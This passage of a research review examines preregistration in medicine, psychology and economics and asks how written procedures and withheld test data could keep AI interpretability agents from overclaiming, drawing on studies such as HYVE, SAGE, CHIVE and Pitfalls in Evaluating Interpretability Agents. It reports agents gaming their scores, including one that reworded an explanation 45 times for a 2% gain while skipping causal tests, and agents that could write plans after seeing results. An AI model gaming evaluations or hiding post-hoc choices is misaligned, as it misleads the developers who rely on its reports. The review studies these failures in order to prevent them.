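| Detailed analysis plan | 200 named sentences, ablation to zero, one error measure, and a rule that the error must rise at least twice as much on Portuguese | Usually nobody | Whether the authors publish a disappointing result |
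| Registered report | The same plan, after reviewers have asked for changes | The journal's reviewers | Whether the authors follow the plan |

A registered report also removes much of the temptation, since the authors no longer need a positive result to get published.

### How closely researchers follow their plans

Medicine has the longest experience with registration. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 clinical trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the trial's protocol or registry entry from before the trial began, and counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors declared the change.

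The 67 trials had 97 planned primary outcomes. The papers reported 76% of these correctly, and 55% of the secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial. Fifty-eight trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction, although all five journals endorsed CONSORT, which requires authors to declare such changes.

The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23, and two journals rejected every letter they received. One reply, quoted in a table in *COMPare*, objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that authors had changed their outcomes without saying so.

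Undeclared changes do not always favour the authors. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of how switching outcomes affects statistical significance. Switching favoured significant results in half the trials, which the reviewers thought was probably an underestimate because they often couldn't see all the outcomes that had been measured.

Psychologists adopted preregistration later and have had similar trouble. Claesen and colleagues examined the first articles to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, from 2015 to 2017. Of 38 plans, they had to set aside four because they could not tell which document was the final plan, and seven because essential details were missing. Six of those seven didn't mention a statistical analysis. That left 27 studies:

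| Deviations from the plan | Studies |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Some, all disclosed | 1 |
| Some, partly disclosed | 15 |
| Some, none disclosed | 9 |

Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding data (12). Many were minor. Some authors had removed duplicate IP addresses without planning to, because they considered it standard practice, and others had changed an analysis at a reviewer's request. One team did disclose that it had tested 81 children instead of 80. Claesen and colleagues stress that deviations are not evidence of p-hacking. They also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, which made those plans easier to keep. A developer who scored agents on how well they kept to their plans would reward vagueness in the same way.

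This sample was small and came from the early days of preregistration, but later work in psychology is no more encouraging. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. In 60% of the studies, researchers had left out a planned hypothesis, added a new one, reversed a prediction or changed a hypothesis's importance. The paper did not find enough evidence that the added or altered hypotheses were more often statistically significant, so carelessness may explain many of the changes. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) assessed 300 studies and again found frequent undisclosed deviations, with no improvement in compliance over time. More comprehensive templates did typically lead to plans that another researcher could carry out.

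Adherence to preregistered plans is also poor outside *Psychological Science*. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four manuscripts (28% of the sample) followed their plans or disclosed every deviation. Economists and political scientists, who tend to write longer plans, have the same problem. Claesen and colleagues cite Ofosu and Posner's review of 93 pre-analysis plans, in which more than a third of the papers did not adhere to the planned hypotheses.

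### Whether preregistered studies report fewer positive results

If preregistration prevents p-hacking, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results than other studies. Several teams have tested this, but none could randomly assign researchers to preregister, so the studies they compared may have differed in other ways.

Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 non-preregistered ones on similar topics from the same years, excluding registered reports. They also describe earlier work by Scheel and colleagues (2021), who compared registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers, and by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), who examined a mix of registered reports and other preregistered studies in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*.

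| Type of preregistration | Positive results with it | Positive results without it |
|---|---|---|
| Registered reports only (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% |
| Registered reports and other preregistered studies (Schäfer and Schwarz) | 64% | 79% |
| No registered reports (van den Akker and colleagues) | 69% | 68% |

Stricter forms of preregistration show larger effects in the table, but strictness is probably not the only cause. Journals accept registered reports before the results exist, so they publish disappointing studies that would otherwise have gone unpublished. This lowers the share of positive results even if nobody p-hacks. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, such as someone else's surprising finding. The teams also counted positive results differently. Scheel's team took the first hypothesis in each paper and counted partial support as positive,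 which helps explain the 96%.

Schäfer and Schwarz also found no significant difference between the average effect in registered reports (a correlation of 0.18) and in other preregistered studies (0.22), which doesn't fit the pattern. They had only 16 registered reports, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

The matched comparison is also flawed because van den Akker and colleagues counted results differently in the two groups. For the preregistered studies, they counted results that matched a registered hypothesis, but for the others they had to count nearly every test in the results section. Many of those tests were probably secondary, so researchers had no reason to p-hack them. The preregistered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 people, against 116), and more of them based the sample size on a power analysis (55%, against 23%). But people who preregister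 may just be more careful, so preregistration itself may not have caused these differences either.

Parapsychology is an unusual test of preregistration, because anyone who thinks psychic powers don't exist can treat every significant result as a false positive. Wiseman and Watt note in *Study preregistration* (2026) that the field had a prototype of registered reports long before mainstream psychology did, and that these reports contained fewer significant results than conventional articles. Publication bias could also account for some of this difference.

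The most direct comparison of brief and detailed plans comes from economics. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly 16,000 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, such as too many results just past the threshold for significance. Preregistered trials showed about as much p-hacking as the rest, but those with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less. Economists choose whether to write a full plan, however, so the plans themselves may not have caused the difference. Those who write one may have more experience, larger budgets or a stricter funder. They may also write one mainly when the right analysis is obvious, which leaves less room for p-hacking.

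Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones had been registered before publication.

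Kaplan and Irvin found a strong clue that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported a success, which is almost exactly the earlier rate.

However, much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. The outcomes changed too. By the paper's own list, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured things like blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the later ones. The rest counted events such as heart attacks and deaths, which are harder to prevent. The change in outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because among the trials that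 counted events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

The ClinicalTrials.gov registry opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had started before then, so they must have registered partway through. They could still have done so before anyone knew the results, but that is not strict preregistration. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

The literature on preregistration needs careful reading, as one retraction shows. Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of replications succeeded when four laboratories used preregistration, large samples and other good practices to make and retest 16 new discoveries. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists' attitudes to preregistration, cites the work as evidence that such practices can drastically increase replication. But Protzko and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without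 these practices, and *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted their paper in September 2024. The journal's reasons included two problems that its reviewers had missed. The paper wrongly said that the analyses behind its headline claim were preregistered, and the authors had chosen some of those analyses with knowledge of the data.

The evidence suggests that a vague plan does little, and that a plan does more if it is specific and if someone other than the researcher holds it and checks it. Brodeur's results support the claim about specificity. The evidence on outside review is weaker, because registered reports differ from ordinary papers in many ways. Both claims are worth testing on agents, because a developer can assign the type of plan at random, which none of these studies did.

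### Plans that an agent writes after looking

The registration date of a clinical trial is informative because the patients' outcomes don't exist yet when the plan is registered. But a language model that is already available can be tested at any time, so an agent can ablate F, see the result within seconds, write a plan that predicts it, register the plan and run the same ablation again.

If an agent wrote its plan after seeing results, the plan could still be specific and accurately dated, and the agent would follow it to the letter, unlike nearly all of the psychologists in Claesen's sample. But the plan would give no protection against p-hacking. This can happen without any dishonesty, because the agent will see plenty of results while getting its code to work.

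In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that researchers should still preregister. The paper covers experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, such as tests of whether they share human biases, but its argument applies just as well when an agent is doing the research. Vaccaro sees a danger in these experiments because they are cheap to run and leave almost every choice open. Experiments on people also leave many choices open, but each attempt is expensive. Standard AI benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but their test questions and scoring are fixed.

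To illustrate this, Vaccaro tested models for *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number that someone has just mentioned. The experiment crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

$$9 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 5 \times 2 = 2{,}430$$

On the anchoring index, people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could have picked versions that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. This range is somewhat exaggerated, because each version used only one question and a real study would average over several. But the researcher would still be free to choose the model and prompt.

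Under Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the rules for unusable answers and the statistical test. They also describe their pilot work, including how many prompts and which models they tried. This history is the main defence against plans written after seeing results, and it relies on honesty. Vaccaro accepts that researchers can lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. That risk may deter a professor with a reputation to lose, but it is less clear why it would deter an agent.

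The economists Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes p-hacking easy. Both have a point. Sceptical readers can also try other versions of such a cheap experiment, but reviewers with a deadline seldom do.

An agent could get around this problem by registering a whole set of versions and reporting every result. For F, four sets of sentences, two kinds of ablation and three error measures would make 24 runs, which an agent could easily do. Having already seen some of the results would matter less, because the agent could not hide the others. But it could still choose 24 versions likely to favor its claim, and a reader could not tell this from the plan.

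Vaccaro's case also relies on evidence from human science, and overstates it. The paper says that preregistered studies tend to have smaller effects and more null results, and cites *Preregistration in practice* among its sources, but that study found no significant difference in either.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose preregistering a study for a model that has not been released, so that researchers cannot see its results or tune a prompt to it beforehand. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model comes out, the researcher runs the procedure on it and reports the result.

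Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew there was no effect to find. In one, models had to say whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by a human or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was always "human". In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The later day was lower about half the time. They ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether a successful configuration also worked on the next model released.

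| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| 95% interval for that share | 54–88% | 58–84% |
| Success rate of all configurations | 12% | 24% |
| Success rate after success on the previous model | 26% | 27% |

The last two rows are calculated from the paper's published results, and they change how the headline figures look. With the food diaries, a configuration that had just worked was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next model, so most of these "hacks" were probably luck. Coin tosses for each of the 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional significance test would require 59%, and only two of the 44 hacks reached that. With the peer reviews, earlier success roughly doubled a configuration's chance of working on the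 next model, so some configurations seem to push different models in the same direction.

This doesn't undermine the proposal's logic, because p-hackers exploit luck too, and a fresh model removes that luck. But fresh data might do the same. Thomas and colleagues did not check how many hacks would have failed on the same model with 100 new reviews or diaries, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from changing the model.

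They also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on it. The results held up reasonably well against a hypothetical researcher who chose configurations more cunningly. Even if that researcher always registered the one with the highest score, or the one that had worked most often so far, at least 60% of the hacks still failed. When the models all came from a single company, at least 50% failed, though the sample was small.

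Committing in advance matters more than using a new model. Four of the six models released after the registration were vulnerable to at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who waited for a new model and then searched would often have found a hack. The protocol also has to let real effects through. When the team resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower more often, the effect replicated on the next model about as often as it did in a second measurement on the same model.

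The drawback is a delay, which would have been a median of about ten days for someone who registered on a random day during the study. Thomas and colleagues suggest building the protocol into autonomous research systems, which would have to commit to a procedure before the model for the final test was available.

### What a developer can keep from an agent

The next model is often no use to an interpretability agent. F belongs to one model, and the next will need a new SAE, which won't contain F. The agent could instead register its search procedure and predict that in the next model it will find a feature whose ablation harms Portuguese more than Spanish. That would be a good test of a general claim, but it would provide little evidence about F. The wait would also be longer, because the ten-day figure includes models from companies that don't let outsiders read the activations.

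A developer can withhold data and tools from the agent. For example, one person could write 200 new sentences in Portuguese and Spanish and keep them on a server the agent can't reach. The agent would explore freely with its own sentences, then file a plan. The server would run the planned ablation on the new sentences only after the plan was filed. Alternatively, the agent could have access to recorded activations from the start but get access to ablation only after filing its plan. Software could enforce this by freezing the agent's plan.

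Preregistration is easier to verify for agents than for people. A registry doesn't show what a psychologist has already looked at, but a developer can log every experiment an agent runs. If the log is complete and includes any subagents, anyone can check whether the agent had seen the result before it wrote the plan. A program would take seconds to do this, whereas the COMPare team needed one to seven hours per trial.

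Withheld sentences prevent the agent from picking the prompts that happened to work, but they don't correct a badly chosen test. An agent could have preregistered the three tests that Quirke's attention head passed, followed the plan and still reached a false conclusion. A reviewer who read the plan before the experiment could have asked for the control that exposed the error. Registered reports provide this review, but a registry does not.

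## Interpretability agents that were given a written procedure

The obvious way to test whether a procedure reduces overclaiming is to give interpretability agents the same task with and without it, then grade the claims in their reports. No such experiment seems to have been published, though a limited search could have missed one. Several teams have built agents around a written procedure and measured the quality of the resulting explanations, and one also ran the same model without the procedure.

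### The closest thing to a controlled comparison

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HYVE, an agent that works out what each component of a known circuit does. The paper compares HYVE with Claude Code on 31 small circuits with 55 components. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same information, but only HYVE had to follow a fixed workflow, which requires a causal experiment on every component.

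Without the workflow, Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. It relied on observation in 12, and in the other four it guessed the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

Both agents nevertheless described the overall task correctly 77% of the time. HYVE did better at explaining individual components, and 94% of its code ran without errors, compared with 69% for Claude Code. The tie on the overall task isn't surprising, because an agent can often infer the task from the examples. An agent that sees the input "c, x, a" turned into "0, 1/2, 1/3" can guess that the network tracks the fraction of x's so far. But if it then reports how the network does this, it has no evidence for the claim, and a score based only on accuracy would credit a correct guess as much as a tested finding.

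The comparison suggests that a workflow makes agents run more experiments of the right kind. It provides little evidence about overclaiming, since nobody graded how strongly either agent worded its conclusions. It also doesn't isolate the effect of written instructions, because software moves HYVE from one stage to the next, so the agent can't skip validation. Claude Code might have ignored the same workflow if it had been pasted into its prompt.

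### The stages of the procedure

Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 circuits with known answers. Earlier researchers had made each circuit by compiling a short program into a small transformer, then retraining the transformer to make its weights more realistic. The programs show what each of the circuits' 163 components is supposed to do. In the circuit that tracks the fraction of x's, for example, one layer marks every x and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

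HYVE takes one component at a time:

1. *Observation.* The agent plans and runs code that records the component's activity. The prompt forbids interventions at this stage.
2. *Hypothesis.* It proposes a falsifiable role for the component. If it has already rejected a hypothesis, it must explain why that one failed.
3. *Validation.* It designs an intervention and writes down the result it expects if the hypothesis is right. Then it runs the experiment and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. The prompt tells it to prefer "refute" when the result is ambiguous.
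4. *Classification.* After a refutation it returns to stage 2, with a limit of three hypotheses per component. Once it has been through all the components, it gives each one a label from a list of five and a one-sentence description.
5. *Summary.* It describes how the components work together and what task they perform.

The agent saw that the layer that marks x's produced similar outputs for all tokens except x, for which the output was very different. It hypothesised that the layer detects x. It then swapped the layer's outputs for an x and another token, and the network behaved almost exactly as if the tokens themselves had changed places, which is good evidence for the hypothesis.

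Stage 3 works like a small preregistration because the agent commits to a prediction before the experiment. But the agent also judges the result, and the published workflow includes no independent check of that judgment. This is a weakness because agents in SAEScientist-Bench designed good controls and then misread them.

A relevant intervention can also leave part of a claim untested. One description of the attention head in the same circuit said it attends mainly to the x's, but it attends equally to all earlier positions. A validation plan for this head was to ablate it and check whether the running fraction became less accurate. That would show the head matters, but the result would be much the same whichever positions it attends to. An agent could therefore follow every stage of the procedure and still report a detail it had never tested.

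### Incomplete plans and broken code

Two human annotators scored the validation plans for 17 components on how well they would test the hypotheses, from 0 (no real test) to 2 (a full test). Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores for each plan but published only the averages, so the second column below shows the range of incomplete or unsound plans that each average allows.

| Model running HYVE | Plans that fell short, of 17 | Code runs that failed | Tasks described correctly | The same without validation |
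|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3–5 | 48% | 63% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7–13 | 7% | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5–10 | 20% | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 11–17 | 38% | 25% | 24% |

GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed, often because of ordinary mistakes such as arrays of the wrong shape. Claude's code failed less often, but its tests were not as well designed. The annotators agreed only modestly on the plans (a weighted kappa of 0.37), so small differences in the second column mean little.

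The last two columns come closest to showing whether a required causal test makes explanations more accurate. When the validation stage was removed, scores fell by 10 percentage points with Claude and 14 with Gemini. The drops with GPT-5.4 and Qwen are small enough to be chance, since the standard deviation between runs was as high as 5 points when the team repeated HYVE on a subset of the circuits. The stage therefore seems to help models that can carry it out. However, part of the gain may come from the opportunity to replace a bad hypothesis, which is also lost when validation is removed.

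Khan and colleagues then tried HYVE on a circuit in Meta's Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. They included some components that look important but have little effect when ablated. In one case, Claude hypothesized that an attention head was a main route for the third number. Ablating the head did nothing, so Claude rejected the hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup. Ablating it together with two others reduced accuracy further, which supported the new hypothesis.

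Claude correctly described eight of the ten components and GPT-5.4 six, but Gemini got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. Khan and colleagues report that Gemini often treated signals that merely accompanied the answer as causes of it, which is correlational overreach. Gemini did this even though it had the best task score on the benchmark and the workflow required a causal test. These results cover only one circuit, and the paper doesn't establish whether Gemini's experiments crashed, tested the wrong thing or gave results that Gemini misread.

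The workflow's reporting stage may even encourage overclaiming. If the agent runs out of attempts, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation. But the classification prompt describes all the hypotheses as "validated" and requires exactly one label and one description per component. It has no field for "role not established", so a reader of the final descriptions may be unable to tell which ones passed a test. Khan and colleagues themselves recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a standard format for AI-generated results as a long-term goal, and that format could include a "role not established" field.

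### Rival hypotheses and matched controls

InterpAgent's loop of rival descriptions and matched controls includes a rule that the agent must report two quite different descriptions of a feature if both do equally well. For one feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" both remained plausible. The rule directly limits the agent's claim by stopping it from presenting one explanation as the only one.

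Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each model's refined feature descriptions with its one-shot label. A refined description ranked first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the single original label was competing with as many as four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined description would come first

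$$\frac{4}{5} = 80\%$$

of the time. The results for Claude and Gemini are about what chance would produce, and GPT-4o mini's original label won more often than its share. Refinement may still help, and in individual cases it clearly did, as with the feature for informal French. But the win rates don't show that a typical refined description is better than the original. A fairer test would compare the original with the final description alone, on new texts.

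*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports clearer gains from a similar procedure. Its agent starts with four explanations of a feature, writes texts to test them, and accepts, rejects or revises each one according to the feature's response. The researchers compared the agent's explanations with labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, and used GPT-5 for both. In the deepest layer they tested of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the score for writing new texts that activate the feature was 0.12 with Neuronpedia's labels and 0.67 with the agent's explanations. The score for predicting activations was 0.52 with the labels and 0.68 with the explanations. Each layer's result comes from only ten features.

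Han and colleagues describe the first score as a measure of "causal validity". There is a causal link here, but it runs from the text to the feature. In the notation used earlier for prompts, activations and outputs, the chain is

$$x \rightarrow h \rightarrow y$$

and writing new texts tests the first arrow, whereas a claim about what the feature does to the model's output concerns the second. An agent working on the Portuguese feature F could pass this test and report that its explanation was "causally validated" without ever having steered with F or ablated it. Procedures for agents should therefore specify which link an experiment has to test.

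### An agent that matched a plain labelling pipeline

An agent may also neglect causal tests if its score doesn't reward them. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent they built to improve on Delphi, a widely used labelling pipeline from the research group EleutherAI. Delphi gives texts that activate a feature to a language model and asks it to describe the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 of Delphi's descriptions by hand and found that 19 fell short, seven of them because the feature was better explained by its effect on the output than by the input.

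Their agent could test hypotheses with matched examples, try to disprove its own explanation and steer the model. They compared its explanations of 27 features with those from Delphi and from human interpretability researchers, who could also test prompts and steer the model.

| Explanations by | Detection score | Average of three scores | Features on which they did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 67.6% | 1 |
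| The agent | 80.9% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 83.8% | 13 |

The post's summary reports 58% for the humans, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The humans' 58% is their detection score alone, while the other two figures are averages. The humans' comparable average is about 68%, which is still far below the other two.

For the detection score, a language model reads an explanation and predicts which sentences activate the feature. For the second score, it does the same for individual tokens. The third score compares explanations and texts using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. All three scores measure how well the explanation matches the feature's activity, without testing how changing the feature affects the output.

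For F, "is active on Portuguese text" and "makes the model write Portuguese" would probably get similar detection scores, because either would lead the scorer to pick the Portuguese sentences. The second claim loses no points for lacking causal evidence. A correct causal explanation can even score lower than a description of the input. One human expert wrote that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications, which Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the right mechanism. That explanation got 55% on detection, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input.

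Careful qualifications also lowered scores. For one feature, a human explanation that listed "so" and "thus" before "far", and "to" in "to date", scored 59%. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the human explanations also cover weaker activations, which are noisier and make up more than 98% of all activations, and that the scorer has trouble applying these explanations. This is plausible, but it is the builders' own judgment of which explanations were better.

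The agent adapted to the score. It rarely used the steering tool, and on one feature it reworded its explanation 45 times in a row for a gain of 2%, without running any more tests. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. The tie with Delphi doesn't show that causal tests are useless, because the agent seldom ran them and the score couldn't have reflected their results. A rule to run causal tests may have little effect if the agent is also optimising a score that doesn't depend on those results.

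### When the answer key is a published paper

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* graded an agent on whether it reached the same conclusions as human experts about six circuits with published explanations. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, and its prescribed routine was to interpret the last results, state three to five hypotheses, and propose new experiments with a reason for each. GPT-5 then judged which published explanation each of the agent's explanations matched.

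The comparison system had no such routine and explained each component in one pass from a fixed set of experimental results. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component, but overall it agreed with the experts about as often as the one-pass system did. The agent's logs include some well-designed experiments. For example, to explain attention heads involved in sentences like "John gave a drink to", it tried different verbs and replaced the people with companies. The agent got no credit for this because the evaluation scored only the final explanations.

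Agreement with experts is also a poor measure of whether an explanation came from evidence. When the researchers asked Claude about the best-known of the six circuits, it listed specific attention heads and their roles from memory, but during the analysis it never mentioned recognising the circuit. For another task, it could guess an algorithm similar to the published one without running any experiments.

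To see how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Agreement with the experts dropped substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. Noise would make no difference if the explanations came from memory alone, so both systems were using the data. Below 0.7, agreement changed little, perhaps because memory filled the gaps or because the remaining signal was enough.

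The published explanations can be wrong too. One paper had described a head in the small model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. The researchers checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that wrote "this head sometimes attends to the previous token" would have been more accurate than the published explanation, but a judge grading against that explanation might have marked it down.

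The alternative measure in *Pitfalls* doesn't need an answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, then replacing one head's weights with the other's should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped two sets of weights separately, those that decide where a head looks (KQ) and those that decide what it copies from there (OV). They defined the distance between two heads as

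$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far a swap shifts the model's predictions. They then checked whether heads that the agent had grouped together were closer to each other than to heads in other groups. The resulting score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Across five circuits, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent and the one-pass system mostly averaged around zero, with neither consistently ahead.

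This measure depends on how the model behaves, so it is hard to pass by recalling the published grouping if that grouping is wrong. But it tests only which heads belong together. An agent could group the heads perfectly, describe each group's function incorrectly or far too confidently, and lose no points.

### Explanations scored by counterfactual experiments

Scoring causal claims requires comparing them with experimental results. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, did this for explanations of models' behaviour. Its system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected responses to real prompts. An investigator agent then edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

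In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the same mistake in 1 of 30. This is strong evidence that the original names were misleading the model.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results, not the explanation the investigator also writes, because they expect many explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. They count a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less.

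In these experiments, 204 of 1,637 claims about Gemma did not reproduce when another agent repeated the described edit. Of the rest, 139 came from edits that had changed more than one thing. Some of the failures to reproduce may reflect behaviour that is sensitive to small changes in wording rather than mistakes by the investigator.

Karvonen and colleagues used the remaining 1,294 claims to test three tools that turn a model's activations into readable descriptions. The tools were an SAE with labelled features, a tool that answers questions about activations, and a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in free text. A separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, with or without one of the tools. The scores below are the probability that the agent rated a random true claim above a random false one.

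| What the agent could use | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 |
| Plus the tool that answers questions | 0.810 |
| Plus the natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Plus the SAE | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, even with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for three of 479 true claims (0.6%).

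One likely reason is that these tools describe the activations from a single run, whereas a causal claim compares two runs, one with the suspected cause and one without it. A description may mention parameter names at one point and a range of numbers at another, but it doesn't show what the model would have done with different names. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack this information or current tools fail to extract it.

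An agent can easily supply the missing connection itself. Gemma called a tool to look up the streaming channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied a default value from an unrelated tool, and changing that value eliminated the behaviour. The autoencoder's output referred to famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity. The agent that had only the conversation identified the correct cause.

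The study has important limits as a test of interpretability. The agents could only read activations, because steering or patching might have revealed the answer. All the claims concern edits to prompts, so they don't show what any internal feature does. The behaviours are also mostly simple, whereas Anthropic uses such tools on more complicated ones, where no clean experiment may be available. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence".

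The scoring method would still suit claims about features. "F is the model's Portuguese mechanism" implies that ablating F should severely damage the model's Portuguese. A separate agent could read the claim and predict the results of several new ablations, and its accuracy would be the score. An overclaim would lead to wrong predictions, and an explanation too vague to predict anything wouldn't help. A related experiment suggests that such a score can detect false confidence. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

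CHIVE also gave its investigator agent two sets of written instructions, but the team didn't compare the quality of the resulting explanations. The thorough set required the agent to rule out the main rival explanations and led to about 10 to 15 experiments per behaviour, while the lighter set led to five to eight. The team used the two sets to produce different datasets, with different sample sizes and acceptance thresholds.

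### What a direct trial could look like

The HYVE results suggest that software can get an agent to attempt causal tests it would otherwise often skip, and that these tests improve some models' explanations. It is still unknown whether the procedure leads agents to overstate, understate or accurately state what their evidence supports, because none of these studies compared the wording of the final claims with the experiments in the logs.

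HYVE's benchmark would be a good way to test this. One group of agents could work without a procedure, another could have HYVE's workflow as text in the prompt, and a third could use software that enforces the workflow. All agents should be allowed to write "role not established", so that the format doesn't force them to overclaim. Researchers could then count the interventions in the logs, compare each claim's wording with the experiment behind it, and check the claim against the component's known role. They would also need to count the supported findings in each group to see whether the workflow stops agents from making valid claims. Bai and colleagues have already shown that an automated reviewer can do much of the work of rerunning experiments.

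With Claude Sonnet 4.6, running HYVE on all 84 circuits cost about $148. If every agent made one claim per component, each group would produce 163 claims. If those claims were independent, the sample size formula used earlier would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of unsupported claims from 50% to about 35%. Claims about the same circuit probably aren't independent, so a real trial would need repeated runs or a larger set of circuits to detect an effect of that size.

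## Experiments on instructions to research agents

HYVE combined written instructions with software that enforced them, so its results don't show what the instructions achieved on their own. Outside interpretability, several teams have varied what they tell research agents while keeping the task the same. Most tested bad instructions, such as pressure to finish or a request for a particular result. Their experiments show what a rule for rigour would have to counteract, but give only indirect evidence of how well such a rule would work.

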